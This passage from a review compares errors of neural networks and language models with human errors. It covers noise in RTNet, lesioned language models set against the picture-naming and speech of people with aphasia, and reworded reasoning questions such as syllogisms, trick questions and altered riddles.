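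RTNet is less variable than people, and *Spiking Neural Models for Decision-Making Tasks with Learning* (2025) reports that its network, which provably behaves much like a standard accumulation model, had more regular response times and fewer errors than people. More noise in RTNet's weights would make its answers change as often as people's. But the causes of the variability might still differ, because people also vary with their attention, their alertness and what they have just seen.

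### Chosen noise and hardware noise

None of these studies ran a network on noisy hardware and compared its choices, times and confidence with people's. The closest evidence is an early version of RTNet, in which Rafiei and colleagues added the same amount of noise to every weight of an ordinary trained network. The noise was too weak for some weights and too strong for others, and adding up evidence over many runs often didn't improve accuracy. The researchers solved this by letting the network learn a suitable amount of noise for each weight, whereas hardware noise doesn't adjust to how much a weight matters.

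RTNet also needs new noise in every run. Flipped bits in stored weights and programming errors on analog chips stay the same from run to run, so only an analog chip's read noise is a plausible hardware substitute for RTNet's random weights. But a chip that processed each picture 6.5 times, as RTNet does on average, would lose much of the energy saving that justifies analog hardware.

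## Damaged language models and people with aphasia

A stroke can damage the parts of the brain that handle language, causing a disorder called aphasia. People with aphasia make recognizable kinds of errors, so researchers can damage a language model and check whether it makes the same kinds. They call such damage a lesion, as in medicine.

Clinicians classify aphasia by whether a person speaks fluently, understands others and can repeat what they say, as He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and often leave out small words and word endings, but understand others fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but say little that makes sense, and they understand others poorly. Conduction aphasia mainly impairs repetition and causes errors in the sounds of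 words, which speakers often try to correct. Anomic aphasia, usually the mildest type, makes it hard to find the right word.

Picture naming is a common test for all of these. The Philadelphia Naming Test has 175 pictures, and clinicians sort the answers into seven types. The averages in the table are for 278 patients whose answers Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*.

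| Type of answer | Example for a butterfly | Average number per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | butterfly | 82.7 |
| Semantic error (related meaning) | moth | 7.3 |
| Formal error (similar sound) | buttercup | 20.3 |
| Mixed error (related meaning and similar sound) | dragonfly | 1.6 |
| Unrelated word | table | 10.7 |
| Neologism (not a real word) | flitterfly | 14.0 |
| No response | silence or a description | 38.4 |

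### From reading networks to language models

The method goes back to Hinton and Shallice, who in 1991 damaged a small network that linked written words to meanings. They compared its errors with those of people with deep dyslexia, who may read "apricot" as "peach". Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* that the network made similar errors. Like Hopfield's memory network, it settled into stored patterns. If words with related meanings have neighboring patterns, damage can make the network settle on a neighbor, which would explain such errors.

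In 1993, Plaut and Shallice showed that graded damage to a neural network can produce crossed deficits, in which one lesion impairs reading of one kind of word more than another and a different lesion does the opposite. Neuropsychologists often take this pattern in patients as evidence that the brain handles the two abilities in separate places, but the network produced it without separate modules.

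Both studies used small networks built to imitate particular human abilities. A language model is a harder test because nobody designed it to reproduce patients' errors.

### Noise in one layer

Yang and colleagues damaged LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about pictures. Before any damage, it named 158 of the 175 pictures correctly. The researchers used only these and scaled the results up to 175. They left the part that processes pictures intact, since people with aphasia can usually still recognize objects, and added noise to one of the 40 layers in the language part. Each affected weight w became

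w′ = w(1 + ε),

where ε is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. The noise is therefore typically about as large as the weight itself or larger. At the lowest level, about 18% of the affected weights change sign, and at the highest about 31% do.

Each setting combined one of 40 layers, one of 10 noise levels and one of 10 shares of the layer's 5,120 units to receive noise, from 10% to 100%. The researchers ran each of the 4,000 settings with 50 random seeds, for 200,000 runs in all. The seed determined which units were damaged.

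The share of correct answers fell from 96.5% with the mildest damage to 0.6% with the most severe. Damage to the first layer did the most harm, leaving 20.2% of answers correct on average, compared with 71.9% for the last layer. Noise in the early layers mostly produced no usable answer, noise in the middle and upper layers produced most of the semantic errors, and strong noise in the upper layers produced neologisms (made-up words). For example, damaged models called peas "corn", a pen "Pencil" and a tractor "sassd".

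The damaged model made far fewer formal errors, in which the answer is a real word that sounds like the target, than patients did. These errors made up about 12% of patients' answers on average, and about 38% in patients for whom they were the main error. In the model, they never exceeded about 3.5% when averaged over all layers, or 8.4% in the most susceptible layer. Yang and colleagues explain that the model does not organize words by sound, so damage that disrupts a word's form usually produces a nonword instead of another real word. One of their examples of a formal error is "Pair" for a pear, which a clinician would have counted as correct if a patient had said it aloud.

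Even the mixed errors sounded little like the target words. When the researchers applied a stricter check, 99.6% of the errors that still counted as mixed shared only one sound with the target, at the beginning or end of the word.

### The best match and the typical one

For each patient, Yang and colleagues searched all the runs for the one that matched the most answer types. A type matched if the patient's and the model's totals differed by no more than a limit the researchers derived from how much people's scores vary when they take the test twice. The table shows how much the result depends on the search.

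| Choice of run | Patients matched on at least six types | Patients matched on all seven |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all 200,000 runs | 97.8% | 79.5% |
| Best of 4,000 settings with one seed (average) | 90.9% | 65.9% |
| Median of 50 seeds at the best run's setting | 55.8% | 37.4% |
| Best of five random settings | 34.9% | Not given |
| One random setting | 13.4% | Not given |

The first row shows that the model can produce almost any patient's mixture of errors, but not that a given kind of damage reliably produces that mixture, because the same setting often failed to match with other seeds. The researchers also chose and evaluated each run on the same pictures. A stricter test would be to choose the run using half of the pictures and check the match on the other half.

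The limits were also fairly wide. They allowed a difference of about 16 correct answers and 23 neologisms. The average patient produced only 14 neologisms, so a model that produced none would still count as matching that patient on this type of error.

The study compared totals instead of answers to individual pictures. Suppose a patient misnames half of the pictures and a damaged model misnames exactly the other half. Their totals for correct answers would match, but their error consistency would be −1, the lowest possible score. The matches the study found are therefore evidence that the model makes similar kinds of errors to patients in similar numbers, but not that it misnames the same pictures.

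A match also doesn't show where a patient's damage is. For one patient, the best run had noise in 30% of the units in layer 34, but a setting with weaker noise in 10% of the units in layer 10 also matched at least six types. In a smaller comparison, damaging the units that responded most during picture naming matched 58.3% of patients, while the main method matched 59.4%. Yang and colleagues hope that such models could become "digital twins" of patients, but acknowledge that similar outputs do not imply similar mechanisms.

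### What the random controls rule out

A model might match patients because each of its seven totals often falls in the right range, even if the combinations are unrealistic. To test this, Yang and colleagues drew five real settings at random and checked whether any matched each patient on at least six types. They repeated this 50,000 times, then did the same with artificial sets of totals. The real settings matched 34.9% of patients and the artificial ones 25.8%. When five matching types were enough, the rates were nearly equal, at 62.7% and 63.4%.

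The main text and the supplement describe the artificial totals differently. According to the main text, the researchers drew each of the seven totals independently. Unless they rescaled the totals, one set could combine 150 correct answers with 100 missing ones. Real totals always add up to 175, which alone could give them an advantage. According to the supplement, the artificial totals kept the correlations between answer types, so the advantage would have to come from something else.

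With either method, the controls show that real settings match six types better than the artificial totals do. But the controls allow only five attempts per patient, while the main result comes from a search of 200,000 runs. Without a search of 200,000 artificial sets for comparison, we can't tell how much of the 97.8% comes from the search itself.

### When damaged models write freely

Roll and colleagues reached a much less favorable conclusion about free text and short answers. They damaged five models with about one billion weights each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each lesion zeroed 25% to 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer. The models answered 20 prompts, such as describing a happy memory or repeating a word. For comparison, the researchers used 6,000 transcripts of human speech, with 1,000 for each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia.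 Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash checked all the texts for the same 19 symptoms.

Every symptom appeared in the 112,426 outputs from damaged models, but most were more or less common than in people with aphasia. The meaning was unclear in 45.2% of the human texts and 14.4% of the models' texts. Word-finding trouble appeared in 22.2% of the human texts and 0.3% of the models'. Repetition was more common in the models, at 43.4% compared with 10.9%. One model wrote "the" over and over, and another called a cutting tool a "kneec".

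The symptoms also combined differently. In a smaller sample that speech-language experts had labeled, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a rule for one of the classical types of aphasia, but none of the 255 model texts did.

The damage itself explains little of this contrast. The next table gives the average percentage of stories and other connected texts that show a symptom from each group.

| Symptom group | People | Damaged models | Undamaged models |
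|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Grammar | 17.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Fluency | 15.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Sounds and word forms | 4.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Repetition, stock phrases and going off topic | 14.2 | 33.4 | 32.3 |

The damaged and undamaged models had almost the same averages, partly because many of the lesions did little. Lesions in roughly the last 30% of the layers had almost no effect. The comparison is therefore largely between people and small language models in general. Some of the difference arises because the software always picked the most probable token, which encourages loops. In one test, the loops caused by damage to a feed-forward matrix disappeared when the software sampled tokens at random and penalized repetition.

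The human transcripts also contain hesitations from speech, such as "uh", which a language model would rarely write, whether or not it is damaged.

### Why the two studies disagree

Yang and colleagues' title states that damaged models reproduce patients' patterns, while Roll and colleagues conclude that the patterns are largely distinct. The findings differ partly because the tasks do. A one-word answer leaves little room for repetition or wandering off topic, and each answer falls into one of only seven types. A longer text can show any combination of 19 symptoms, so it can differ from a patient's in many more ways.

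The other main reason is that Yang and colleagues selected the best lesions, while Roll and colleagues described typical ones. The studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. When Roll and colleagues looked for the closest resemblances, they found that damage to the matrices that compute keys gave a symptom pattern like that of anomic aphasia, with a similarity of 0.81 on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. Only this resemblance remained significant after they allowed for the number of comparisons. But the same lesions also had a similarity of 0.70 to the speech of people without aphasia, so the resemblance may only mean that both the aphasia and the damage were mild. Conversely, a random setting from Yang and colleagues' study matched only 13.4% of patients on six types.

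The kind of damage also matters. In an earlier comparison with 81 patients, Yang and colleagues' noise matched 80.7% of them on at least six of the seven types, while deleting weights matched 56.2%. They also tried two versions of deletion that should have had the same effect, but one matched 26.5% of patients on all seven types and the other only 6.7%. The results may therefore depend on technical details or chance.

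### Damage aimed at one type of aphasia

Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia usually follow damage to different parts of the brain, so researchers have looked for parts of a language model that play similar roles. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained copies of two models on transcripts from people with one type or the other. They recorded which components contributed most to this training, then disabled the top 0.5% to 2% of them in the original models.

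They measured the damage with the text-based parts of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test with scores from 0 to 100. Disabling the selected components lowered the score more than disabling the same number at random. In the mixture-of-experts model, damage aimed at Wernicke's aphasia lowered the score faster than damage aimed at Broca's. In the ordinary model, the effects of the two became more similar as the damage grew.

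A lower score shows that the damage was more severe, but not that it produced the intended type of aphasia. The selected components may be important for language in general, so a fairer control would disable equally important components with no special link to aphasia. The evidence for separate types comes mainly from sample answers. For example, the expert-based model with Broca-type damage answered "How are you today?" with only "Yes". A classifier assigned 80% to 95% of texts to the right type, but those texts came from the models trained on patients' transcripts, not from the damaged ones. The undamaged models also scored 94.0 to 94.8, barely above the clinical limit of 93.8, so even slight damage could put them in the range for aphasia.

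He and colleagues searched for lesions more directly. They trained a classifier to recognize healthy speech, different types of aphasia and garbled machine output. They then asked language models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. An attention block contains several heads, which compare tokens in parallel. The search worked in three steps:

1. Disable each head by itself and rank the heads by how much more aphasic the classifier then finds the answer.
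2. Disable more and more of the highest-ranked heads together until the classifier gives the intended type a probability above 50%.
3. Restore any heads that the lesion doesn't need.

The search reached its target in 38 of the 42 combinations of seven models, two tasks and three targets (Broca's, Wernicke's or any aphasia). In one case, it disabled 101 of the 1,600 attention heads in Llama-2-13B-chat. The model's Cinderella story then read "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me", and the classifier gave this text an 89% probability of Broca's aphasia.

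This search resembles an attack with adversarial images, except that it changes the classifier's input indirectly, by altering the model that writes the text. It can therefore succeed by finding text that the classifier mislabels. When He and colleagues ran the same kind of search guided by similarity to patients' transcripts rather than by the classifier, it succeeded in only two of the 42 combinations.

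The type of aphasia also failed to carry over to other prompts, whereas a patient with Broca's aphasia shows it across different speaking tasks. Across all 11 models in the study, including four newer ones, the Broca and Wernicke lesions produced the intended type in only one of 184 answers to new prompts. The lesions still caused general damage. With a typical lesion, a model got four of 15 short questions right, compared with 8.5 without it.

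Partly repairing the lesions did not make the answers healthier either. Restoring a single head usually changed the classifier's label, but 80% of the resulting answers were garbled machine output and only 13% were healthy speech. The lesions for the two types also shared far more heads than expected by chance, and heads that made an answer more Broca-like usually made it more Wernicke-like too.

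The models can nevertheless produce text that resembles a particular type of aphasia. He and colleagues calculated how activations differ for patients' transcripts and added this difference to an undamaged model's activations, a technique called steering. On new prompts, at least one of two experts recognized Broca's aphasia in 44 of 76 answers steered toward it, and Wernicke's in 44 of 77. Unlike a lesion, which only removes parts of the model, steering adds a pattern taken from patients' language. The results therefore suggest that a model can imitate a patient's speech, but that damaging a model does not reliably make it do so.

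### Can the scorers recognize aphasia?

All four studies relied on software to score or check at least some of the models' answers. Yang and colleagues' classifier agreed with experts on 89.2% of answers. The evaluation covers 3,160 answers, the same number they used to train the classifier. If these are the same answers, the classifier could do worse on new ones. A later check found that about 9% of the answers it had labeled as nonwords were real words. Experts scored the patients' answers, so such mistakes affect only the model's side of the comparison.

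The scorers are less reliable for longer texts. Agreement between scorers is often measured with Cohen's kappa, which uses the same formula as error consistency. In Roll and colleagues' study, kappa between Gemini and experts was between 0.12 and 0.47 for the six symptoms that best separated damage to attention from damage to feed-forward blocks. A second model, Gemma 4, gave the same label as Gemini 93.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46 because most symptoms are absent from most texts, and the two would agree about 88% of the time by chance. With a third scorer, a Qwen model, kappa was 0.03. Broad differences between groups of texts are therefore more trustworthy than the rate of any one symptom.

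He and colleagues' classifier recognized only 42 of 92 transcripts from people with Wernicke's aphasia that it had not seen in training. On steered answers, it matched the label of at least one expert 65% of the time, while the two experts agreed with each other 80% of the time. The experts did not label the answers from damaged models, so the 38 successes depend on the classifier's labels alone.

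### Far more damage than a hardware fault

None of these lesions resembles an ordinary hardware fault. Yang and colleagues' noise levels range from about 7 to 13 times the 15% noise on Feng and colleagues' analog chips. Their noise is also confined to one layer, whereas analog noise affects every layer. If the layers' weights are similar in size, 15% noise in all 40 layers would produce about three-quarters as much total squared error as 110% noise throughout a single layer. The lesions are therefore extreme mainly because they concentrate so much error in one place, much as a stroke concentrates damage in one part of the brain.

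Deleting a quarter of a feed-forward matrix in Gemma 3 1B removes about two million weights, while a random bit flip changes only one. Roll and colleagues deleted a whole matrix from one layer of a larger model, with seven billion weights, and found no symptoms. The repetition returned only when they damaged several layers at once. After rare bit flips, most answers stay correct. The flips that do ruin an answer often leave repeated or meaningless tokens, which are closer to the loops in Roll and colleagues' models than to the speech of a person with aphasia.

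## Reasoning errors when a question is reworded

An undamaged language model can also make errors, sometimes only because of how a question is worded. People make such errors too, and psychologists have studied them since the 1960s. Researchers can therefore give people and models the same questions and check whether the same wording misleads both.

### Belief bias

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion has to be true whenever the premises are. For example, if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, then penguins can fly. This argument is valid, but its conclusion is false because not all birds can fly. Now take the argument that all students read and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. Its conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid because the readers who write essays might all be people who aren't students.

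People tend to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) note that people are much less likely to accept one argument when "write essays" is changed to "are professors", though the logic stays the same.

Experimenters separate the effects of logic and belief by using arguments with all four combinations of validity and believability. The invented figures below show how often someone might call each kind of argument valid.

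| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 90% | 60% |
| Invalid argument | 70% | 20% |

This person accepts 75% of valid arguments and 45% of invalid ones, so logic makes a difference of 30 points. Belief makes a difference of 40 points, since the person accepts 80% of believable conclusions and 40% of unbelievable ones. For a perfect logician, logic would make a difference of 100 points and belief would make none.

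Lampinen and colleagues gave newly written syllogisms to several hundred people and to five language models of the time, including GPT-3.5. People and all five models were more accurate when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid arguments had unbelievable ones. In people and three of the models, believability affected judgments of invalid arguments more than judgments of valid ones.

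Even among syllogisms of the same kind, the models tended to do better on the ones that people did better on. This link was statistically significant but weak, with a correlation of roughly 0.26 when calculated from the reported statistics. The models also tended to be more confident about the syllogisms that people judged more quickly.

The researchers also used the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose the two cards that could disprove the rule that every D has a 3 on its back. The right choice is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose D and 3 instead. People do better with a familiar rule, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol.

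Realistic rules helped the models too, but their wrong answers differed from people's. People more often picked the two cards the rule mentions, while models more often picked a card the rule doesn't apply to, such as the F. This difference is less certain than the others, because another way of scoring the models' answers made some of their errors look more human.

Later models may have a different weakness. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that they handled formal logic very well but struggled to judge whether a conclusion was plausible, the opposite of what people tend to do.

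### Trick questions

If a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs $1 more than the camera, how much does the camera cost? The right answer is 20 cents. Many people answer 40 cents, but then the potato alone would cost $1.40. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gave 150 new questions of this sort to a series of OpenAI models and to about 450 people, each of whom answered three. They counted the wrong answer that each question was designed to elicit separately from other wrong answers.

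| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (curie, a smaller version) | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The smaller models mostly failed in ways that people don't, apparently because they could not understand the question. A trick question can mislead a model only if the model understands it fairly well. Human-like errors therefore appeared as the models improved, and mostly disappeared when they improved further.

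The results were similar for questions with a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills (they have none). People missed the false assumption 64% of the time and GPT-3 davinci-003 72%, while ChatGPT-4 answered 88% of these questions correctly.

ChatGPT-4 usually wrote out its reasoning, but that explains only part of its success. When the researchers told it to give just the answer, it still got 88% of the mathematical trick questions right and gave the tempting wrong answer to 10%. Exposure to similar questions may have helped. After seeing two solved examples, davinci-003 went from 2% to 92% correct on one type of question, a type it could solve by repeating a number from the text.

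Models from 2025 and 2026 rarely make the classic errors. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) repeated well-known tests on the latest commercial models and did not find the biases earlier studies had reported. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), every model's answers shifted, on average, in the opposite direction from the human bias. The exception was anchoring, in which a number mentioned beforehand pulls an estimate toward it. On the study's 30 test items, models that reason at length were no less biased than comparable models that don't.

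False assumptions can still mislead newer models. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested four models on recent news. The models got 88% to 96% of ordinary questions right. When the questions contained a factual error, Grok 4 got 70% right and GPT-5 only 19%, barely better than guessing among six options. The test does not show whether people would have missed the same false details.

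### The same altered questions for people and models

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the horse's name. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 such riddles by changing a few words. In the altered version, the cowboy leaves on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday comes three days after Friday.

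Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 people got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered riddles right. About 91% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from treating a straightforward question as a trick question.

The models had probably memorized many of the originals. When given the first 40% of each riddle, they could reproduce up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

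This is strong evidence that the models and these participants erred differently, but the two groups differed in what they knew, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle. Someone who had heard the cowboy riddle many times might also answer "the horse's name" without noticing the word "Monday". Extended reasoning, which the models did not use, might also have helped them notice the change.

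*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found similar failures on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The best of the 11 models tested solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the variants, often because they repeated the original solution. Asking the models to think step by step helped, but they still did worse on the variants than on the originals.

Some tests are designed in a way that exaggerates how often models fail reworded questions. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) required its puzzle writers to start again if large models solved an altered puzzle. In one example, one person opens 100 lockers and another closes every second one. That leaves 50 open, but a Gemini model answered 10, the solution to the better-known puzzle.

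*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) found much closer agreement between people and models. The study tested 142 people and 46 models on short descriptions of everyday situations, each with two possible endings. If a pot of soup is on the stove and someone turns on the stove, nearly everyone correctly says that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, it gets colder, but people and models often choose "warmer". People averaged 71% correct. When people in a second group were later given the questions they had got wrong again, they tended to make the same errors, so carelessness can't explain most of the mistakes.

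The questions fell into 11 categories with two formats each. Across these 22 groups, the scores of Gemma 4 12B, a Google model, correlated at 0.89 with people's accuracy. This was the best match among the 46 models, so it overstates how human-like a typical model is, and the agreement on individual questions was only moderate. More accurate models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which got 90% right, resembled people less. As with altered pictures, some of the difference may arise because a very accurate model has few errors to compare.

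Two other studies found shared difficulties. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) found that people and weaker models both had trouble with verbs such as "kiss", which can describe something one person does or two people do together. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that models' errors fell into much the same categories as people's, though order affected the models less strongly and consistently.

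### Typing errors and irrelevant text

Changes to a question's wording can lower a model's score even when the correct answer stays the same. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typing errors lowered GPT-4o's score on 100 school math problems from 90% to 70%, even though it reasoned step by step. *Brittlebench* (2026) found smaller drops of several points from typing errors and changed spacing, and Claude Opus 4.5 was about as sensitive as models with public weights.

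Irrelevant facts can do more harm. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that adding two irrelevant facts to math problems in Bangla lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%. *DAGGER* (2026), which also used Bangla problems, reports drops of up to 40.7 points for small models and of 14 to 20 points for models designed to reason. The most harmful additions were quantities that belonged to someone or something related to the subject of the question.

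In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) added a passage of about 37 words to each of 60 graduate-level economics problems. The passage looked relevant but didn't affect the solution. Accuracy fell by 12.3 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Step-by-step reasoning often helps a model recover from a bit flip, but here models that reason by default lost as much accuracy as models that can't. The models also rated the problems as easier with the extra passage.

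A much longer addition had almost no effect on average accuracy. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each question, and GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on each of four tests. The amount of irrelevant text seems to matter less than whether it looks relevant.

Average accuracy was stable, but accuracy on individual questions changed in both directions. On one test, GPT-5.4's overall accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, but it fell by about 26 points, after a correction for chance, on the tenth of questions where it lost the most. The nonsense raised its accuracy on other questions. The affected questions differed from model to model, and the average correlation between two models' changes was zero. These changes can't be human-like in general, because models that all resembled people would also resemble one another.

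None of these studies of typing errors and irrelevant text tested people on the altered questions. A plausible but irrelevant number might easily mislead a student, but thousands of meaningless words probably wouldn't, because the student would skip them.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer easy questions. The test has 544 questions in 136 groups, each with an original question and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change details of a picture. One question is how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

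The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. They averaged 86% on a stricter measure, the chance of being right on all four tries at each of a question's four versions (16 tries in total). The best model on this measure, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

If a model had an independent 97% chance of success on each try, it would be right 16 times in a row only 61% of the time. The actual scores are higher because a model that fails a question once tends to fail it again, while it answers most other questions correctly every time.

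People would probably not score 100% either. Four people tried each original question once, and on the questions that Kelly and colleagues kept, 90.8% of their answers were right, which is lower than the single-try accuracy of the five best models. If each answer independently had a 90.8% chance of being right, 16 in a row would be right about 21% of the time, although people's errors probably cluster too. Nobody gave people the variants or asked them to repeat a question, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

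The choice of questions also favored errors that people don't make. An original question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, and each variant had to cause an error in at least one of seven models. Kelly and colleagues then removed every group in which fewer than three of the four people had solved the original question. This discarded many questions that were hard for both people and models. The test can therefore show that models make errors people don't, but not what share of the models' errors are of this kind. Most of the 18 models came out after the question writers had finished, so the questions were not chosen to defeat those models.

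People and models also found different subjects difficult. People did best on questions about pictures and worst on math and reasoning, while models were nearly perfect on math and worst on pictures. Across 19 narrower subjects, the correlation between people's and models' accuracies was −0.64. The selection of questions may also have contributed to this. Because models are good at math, the question writers may have needed more laborious math questions to make one fail, and those would be harder for people too.

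About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture, and 8% came from answering a familiar version of the question or accepting a false assumption. People made the second kind of error too. When a question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

### Why some errors look human

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for belief bias in models. Models may copy bad arguments from text that people wrote, or models and people may both learn from experience that believable conclusions are usually true. Someone who can't work out the logic will often be right to trust a believable conclusion. Researchers could separate these explanations by changing a model's training text, but Lampinen and colleagues did not do this.

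To look for a cause inside the models, Studdiford and Lupyan identified units that respond to the particular content of a situation, such as soup or a wagon, and others that respond to its abstract structure. Disturbing the content units disproportionately reduced the models' resemblance to people. They conclude that people and models both rely heavily on matching patterns. The experiment is direct evidence of this for the models but only suggestive for people, because two systems can make the same errors for different reasons.

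Familiarity with published questions helps explain why models solve famous riddles but fail altered ones, and it may be one reason they now answer the classic trick questions correctly. It can't explain belief bias on newly written syllogisms.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that language models tend to give answers that are likely as text, even when likelihood should not matter, because they are trained to predict the next word. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence, but 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely word sequence. It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when the numbers were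 changed to 7/5 and 31.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the prediction follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies how likely an answer is in advance by how well it fits the evidence. Suppose a common sentence is 100 times as likely in advance as a rare one, but the coded message fits the rare one five times as well. The common sentence is still 20 times as likely overall. If the message fits the rare sentence 1,000 times as well, the rare one is ten times as likely. A model that decodes more carefully should therefore make fewer such errors.

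OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length, fits this account. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy and colleagues (2024) found that o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but was still more accurate when the answer was a likely sequence of words.

McCoy and colleagues did not test people on these tasks, but a model's sensitivity to probability could produce both human-like and unhuman errors. A believable conclusion seems likely to a person and is also likely as text, so it can mislead both people and models. GPT-4 did much better with a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places than with one that shifts it by 12, and the 13-place cipher is over 100 times as common online. A person counting through the alphabet has no obvious reason to find 12 places harder than 13.
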